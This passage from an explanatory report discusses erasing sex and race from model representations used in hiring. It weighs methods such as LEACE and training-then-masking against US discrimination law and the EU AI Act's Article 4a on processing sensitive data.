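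Two other remedies were also tested. Models trained on redacted documents still picked up some of the bias, because gender remained partly recoverable. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the preference by construction, but it admitted fewer women and a less prepared class than the rubric did. The original model's slight bias against men did not reflect the real scores, so correcting for it unfairly penalised women.

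The experiment probably overstates somewhat how well the rubric works, because the admissions office whose scores served as the truth also helped choose the criteria. A rubric would look worse if it omitted something that mattered to later success. A rubric also takes a lot of staff time, and biased labels can still distort the weight of a legitimate criterion. For instance, if women do public service more often, a model trained on scores biased against women may give it too little weight.

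A rubric seems the better starting point for an employer that can state what the job needs. People have to argue about which features are legitimate before training a model, and a rejected applicant can understand the result. Erasure is more useful where nobody can list the criteria, as with X-rays, or where an organisation wants to reuse or share the same vectors for several purposes. It is also much quicker to try on an existing system. With either approach, the employer can compare the result with other models of similar accuracy before choosing one.

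### What to record

Anyone who relies on an erased representation to make decisions should keep the following:

1. The complete decision rule, including the version of the model and eraser, the exact prompt and document format, the cut-off, and who can overrule the result.
2. Selection rates for each group before and after erasure, at the actual cut-off and at stricter and looser ones. The overall selection rate belongs beside them, because a model that rejects everyone has no gap.
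3. A person-by-person comparison of the old and new decisions. If erasure replaces 40 of the men hired with 40 other men, every group's rate stays the same, but 80 people get a different answer.
4. Error rates for each group, separately for qualified and unqualified people, and later job performance where the employer has it.
5. Swap tests under realistic conditions, with indirect cues such as colleges and hobbies as well as names.
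6. The alternatives that the employer tried, with their accuracy and group gaps, and the reason for choosing one over the others.
7. Results from a pilot on new applicants, along with the size of gap that would make the employer suspend the system and the date of the next check.

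## Whether the law allows protected data to be used for erasure

An employer that wants to stop its model from using sex has to use sex itself, because fitting an eraser requires people whose sex is on record. A rejected applicant could argue that this is discrimination too. Much depends on when the employer uses the labels:

| Use of the labels | Examples | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
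| Auditing | Training probes, comparing hiring rates | Low |
| Fitting | LEACE, task-conditional LEACE, Obliviator, the conditional autoencoder | Unsettled |
| Deciding about each person | Oracle LEACE, the orthogonalisation method for chest X-rays, separate cut-offs for men and women | High |

No court appears to have ruled on any eraser. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim found no case law on whether developers may consider race when making a model fairer. No later ruling seems to have settled the question, so lawyers argue by analogy.

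### Auditing

American employers and governments routinely count people by race and sex, and courts rarely object. Kim cites a challenge to the census in which a court distinguished collecting racial data from using it to classify people, and did not apply strict scrutiny, the demanding test that government racial classifications must pass.

Acting on an audit can be legally riskier than running one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly everyone due for promotion was white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the exam would have broken disparate impact law, and the Court found that it lacked one. But the Court said that an employer may consider race when designing a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone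 a fair opportunity.

Kim reads *Ricci* as protecting firefighters who had spent time and money preparing for an exam that the city had promised to use. Hardly anyone prepares for a résumé model that way, so the ruling may not matter much for such models. An employer can still reduce the risk by fitting its eraser before applications open and by not rescoring applicants after seeing who scored highest.

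### The case for allowing labels in training

*Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (Harned and Wallach, 2020) compares three ways to handle race in a hiring model. Developers can hide it completely, let the model use it throughout, or use it in training and hide it when the model makes decisions. Hiding race completely leaves proxies for race in place. Xerox, for example, used a model to predict how long applicants would stay in the job, and commuting distance was one of the best predictors. Xerox withheld that feature because addresses reveal race. Letting the model use race throughout gives a plaintiff direct evidence of disparate treatment.

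Harned and Wallach prefer the remaining option, which they call partial blinding. They compare it to an audit, which uses the same data for the same purpose, but after the decisions rather than before. Every applicant also faces the same model. LEACE fits this description because its fitted formula contains only the applicant's vector and fixed numbers.

Kim asks whether anyone was worse off because of their race. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a promotion to a woman after his employer advertised the job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The federal appeals court found no discrimination, because he had only faced more competition. Similarly, a developer might discover that supervisors' ratings mark down Black workers who are as productive as their colleagues, and remove the ratings. Removing them takes race into account, but no white applicant had a right to the biased ratings.

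She adds that nobody can say which model an applicant was entitled to, because developers make many arbitrary choices and removing one person from the training data can change the decision about someone else. This argument is weaker for erasers than for other fairness methods, because an eraser usually edits a finished representation, so the obvious comparison is the same system without the eraser. A careful employer should compare the old and new decisions person by person, and will then have a list of the people the eraser disadvantaged.

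Kim does not think every use of race in training is lawful. A developer who used it to find proxies for Black applicants, and then trained the model to exclude those applicants, would plainly be discriminating. She calls the legal status of methods that remove bias automatically "quite uncertain". Developers are safer if they can give a substantive reason for each removal, such as unreliable data, and at greater legal risk if the method seems designed to produce proportional results. Erasers are automatic, and it is hard to give a substantive reason for removing a particular direction from a 768-dimensional space other than its link with the attribute.

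In a footnote, Harned and Wallach concede that partial blinding has no legal advantage if the features that separate two applicants are proxies for race and irrelevant to the job. The employer would then have to defend its model as affirmative action. They also warn against a "kitchen sink" approach that includes features whether or not they are relevant, and embedding an entire résumé is very close to that approach.

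### The case against

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They argue that constitutional cases, particularly on university admissions, increasingly forbid fixed numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. Jason Bent asks in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) whether an employer may use race to counteract a disparity its algorithm would otherwise produce. According to Kim, he concludes that building in a race-based constraint for this purpose is disparate treatment under Title VII, so the employer would have to justify it as affirmative action.

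The Supreme Court has since made these arguments stronger:

- In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities and warned them not to achieve the same thing indirectly.
- In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), it held that an employee challenging a transfer under Title VII has to show some harm, but not significant harm.
- In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

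Title VII also lets a plaintiff win by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if the employer had other motives. An employer that fitted an eraser to raise women's scores would find it hard to deny such a motive. The Justice Department's 2025 guidance similarly treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an organisation chooses them to help a particular group.

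None of those three rulings was about training a model, though, and all concerned decisions about people whose race, sex or sexual orientation the decision-maker knew or could see. *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* is a closer analogy. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school, partly to make its intake more diverse. Application reviewers were not told anyone's race. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

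Fitting an eraser with protected labels is probably not discrimination in itself. The legal risk depends more on how the eraser affects people's results. In the example with names, task-conditional LEACE removes the influence of names and leaves the qualification unchanged, so a rejected man would have to claim that he deserved credit for having a man's name. Ordinary LEACE gives qualified women 11.5 points and qualified men 8.5. With a cut-off of 10, the employer would hire every qualified woman and reject every qualified man. Those men would have a real grievance, even though the model never received their sex as an input.

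Fitting an eraser on the same vectors it will edit removes sampling error. But if those vectors belong to current applicants, each applicant's recorded sex slightly affects the formula that produces their own score. This makes it harder for the employer to claim that it used sex only in training. Fitting on past applicants is legally safer but makes the erasure less exact.

An employer that uses each applicant's protected attribute when making hiring decisions has a much weaker legal case. Kim argues that even this can be lawful if a feature has a different meaning for different groups. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending less strongly for minority defendants than for white ones, so a model that ignores race would overstate the risk for some minority defendants. The statistical point is sensible, but it seems optimistic to expect American courts to accept this argument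 after 2023.

### Title VII's ban on adjusting scores

In 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank Black and Hispanic test-takers only against members of their own group, according to the National Association of Scholars' *The Score Test Rigging before Ricci*. The same answers could therefore earn different reported scores. The Labor and Justice Departments reached opposite conclusions about whether this practice, known as race-norming, was legal and fair, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*.

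Under a ban Congress passed in 1991, an employer selecting people for jobs or promotions may not "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, use "different cutoff scores" for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, section 2000e-2(l), 2011).

Oracle LEACE uses a separate shift for each sex, which is very close to race-norming. An employer that used it on test results would almost certainly break the rule. Courts have allowed few exceptions. One is *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), in which a federal appeals court accepted different push-up standards for male and female FBI trainees.

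Ordinary LEACE is a harder case because it applies one formula to everyone without using the applicant's recorded sex. No reported ruling seems to address such an adjustment, so the answer has to come from the wording of the ban. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) took this approach soon after the ban, interpreting its key terms to decide whether the state could keep its procedures for certifying job candidates.

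The employer could first argue that its model is not an "employment related test". Kim thinks the term might exclude a model that relies on someone's history, such as the contents of a résumé, instead of their answers to set tasks. This argument would not help an employer whose model uses online assessment results.

The employer could also argue that it adjusted no scores, because the only scores came from the erased vectors. This argument is less convincing if the employer also scored the original vectors to see what the eraser had changed.

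The employer's best argument is probably that LEACE does not alter scores "on the basis of" sex. A man and a woman with identical records get identical vectors, and a woman with a typically male name gets the same adjustment as the men. But the employer used sex to calculate the formula, which uses names to offset the men's advantage in qualifications. Harned and Wallach quote two scholars who say that selecting people by a race inferred from their zip code is the same as selecting them by race, only in two steps. A court that took this view could well apply the ban to LEACE.

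Relying on the narrower reading would be unwise, because task-conditional LEACE mostly avoids the problem. It leaves equally qualified men and women with the same average score, at least for linear models and on the data used for fitting. Erasers that achieve full independence are the hardest to defend legally if the groups' qualifications differ, because the employer then has to hire equal shares of each group. Kim expects courts to reject methods that aim for proportional outcomes, since they resemble quotas.

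### Training with the attribute, then masking it

A related method changes the model instead of the vectors. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, recommend it for predicting whether defendants will miss a court date, building on earlier work by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. For a linear model, it has three steps:

1. Collect past cases with the outcome Y, the permitted features X and the protected attribute Z.
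2. Use least squares to fit Y = a + bX + cZ.
3. Score each new person as a + bX + cZ̄, where Z̄ is the average of Z over everyone.

Since cZ̄ is the same for everybody, Z has no direct effect on the ranking. But including Z in step 2 changes the weight on X. If developers leave Z out, X acts partly as a proxy for Z, and its weight becomes b + cα instead of b, where α is the average change in Z for each unit of X.

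Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 imaginary defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. As a result, 73% of defendants with a record are Black, compared with 22% of those without one, and α, the difference between these two shares, is about 0.505. With race in the model, the weight on a criminal record (b) is 0.541 and the weight on race (c) is 0.330. Without race, the weight on a criminal record rises by 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.17, to 0.707.

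| Model | Weight on a criminal record | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race throughout | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Never uses race | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Trains with race, then masks it | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Masking narrows the gap but does not close it, because more of the Black defendants have a record. Like task-conditional erasure, it leaves the part of the gap that a permitted feature explains. If biased policing produced some of those records, masking leaves that bias too. To address this bias, Yang and Dobbie offer a second method, which fits the model only on white defendants and applies it to everyone. In the example, it lowers the average predicted risk to 0.20 for white defendants and 0.53 for Black defendants. On real data from New York City, both methods would have led to substantially fewer Black defendants in detention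 than commonly used algorithms.

Yang and Dobbie argue that a masked model is lawful because the Constitution forbids treating people differently because of race, and the model gives the same score to two people who differ only in race. Prince and Schwarcz object that "in a very real sense, the process explicitly discriminates", since it begins by fitting a weight to race. Yang and Dobbie answer that leaving race out of training lets proxies for race disadvantage Black defendants, while leaving out every feature correlated with race would leave almost nothing to predict with.

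### When similar models disagree after masking

Masking works only if the model has given Z the right weight. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested this by predicting loan defaults from American mortgage data and German credit data. The models used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and often sets many of them to zero. The lasso was inconsistent in whether it selected race or sex and in how much weight it gave them. After Gillis masked those attributes, the models produced meaningfully different outcomes and disparities.

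The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the employer has no data on who is qualified, and first names match sex perfectly. Since 64% of men and 52% of women would do the job well, a model can raise its prediction for men by 12 percentage points in several ways:

| Points for recorded sex | Points for first name | Before masking (men, women) | After masking (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
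| 12 | 0 | 64%, 52% | 58%, 58% |
| 6 | 6 | 64%, 52% | 61%, 55% |
| 0 | 12 | 64%, 52% | 64%, 52% |

The three models make identical predictions until the employer masks sex. The lasso does not favor any of them, because the weights add up to 12 points in each. Real embeddings are close to this. For example, the embeddings of the admissions files already revealed gender, so adding recorded gender would have contributed almost nothing.

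Gillis argues more broadly that masking requires isolating and removing the effect of race or sex in a model, which is unrealistic when many features correlate with the attribute and the model selects among them only to predict well. Gillis therefore doubts that discrimination law should keep judging algorithms by their inputs, and warns against the "myth of algorithmic colorblindness".

A defender of input-based methods could blame how the lasso was fitted. If the developers exempt recorded sex from the penalty, the model in the example will put all 12 points on sex, because the penalty still applies to names. Masking then removes the whole effect. LEACE also avoids this problem, because it measures the covariance with Z directly and does not depend on which features a penalised model selects. These fixes work for linear models, but a neural network has no single weight on sex to exempt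 or check.

Outcomes such as hiring rates do not show whether an employer relied on the qualification or on names, and a disparate treatment claim depends on that difference. Gillis's results are a good reason to check a masked model's decisions, and to refit the model several times to see whether those decisions change, but its inputs still matter.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly permits the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Originally, this permission covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026.

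Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, may now process sensitive data as far as strictly necessary to meet their duties on bias. Article 4a also covers the organisations that use such systems (deployers), and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may process such data only where strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias.

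Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
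6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The main duties for high-risk hiring systems begin on 2 December 2027, but the European Union made the permission available earlier so that providers could prepare.

"Detection and correction" seems to cover both auditing and fitting, but the conditions are awkward for erasure. An eraser needs retesting whenever the model or the applicants change, so an employer that has deleted its labels may have to collect them again. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard for an employer to send labels to the company that built its hiring tool.

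An employer that wants to erase sex from a representation does not need Article 4a. The GDPR does not class sex as sensitive data, so an ordinary legal basis for using it is enough. Permission to process the data, whether under Article 4a or an ordinary legal basis, is not a defence to a discrimination claim about the resulting decisions.

The permission also depends on the purpose. A hospital that erases ethnicity from its vectors because its diagnostic model works badly for some groups is correcting bias. If it erases ethnicity only to protect patients' privacy before sharing the vectors, Article 4a does not apply, and the hospital needs another exemption under the GDPR.
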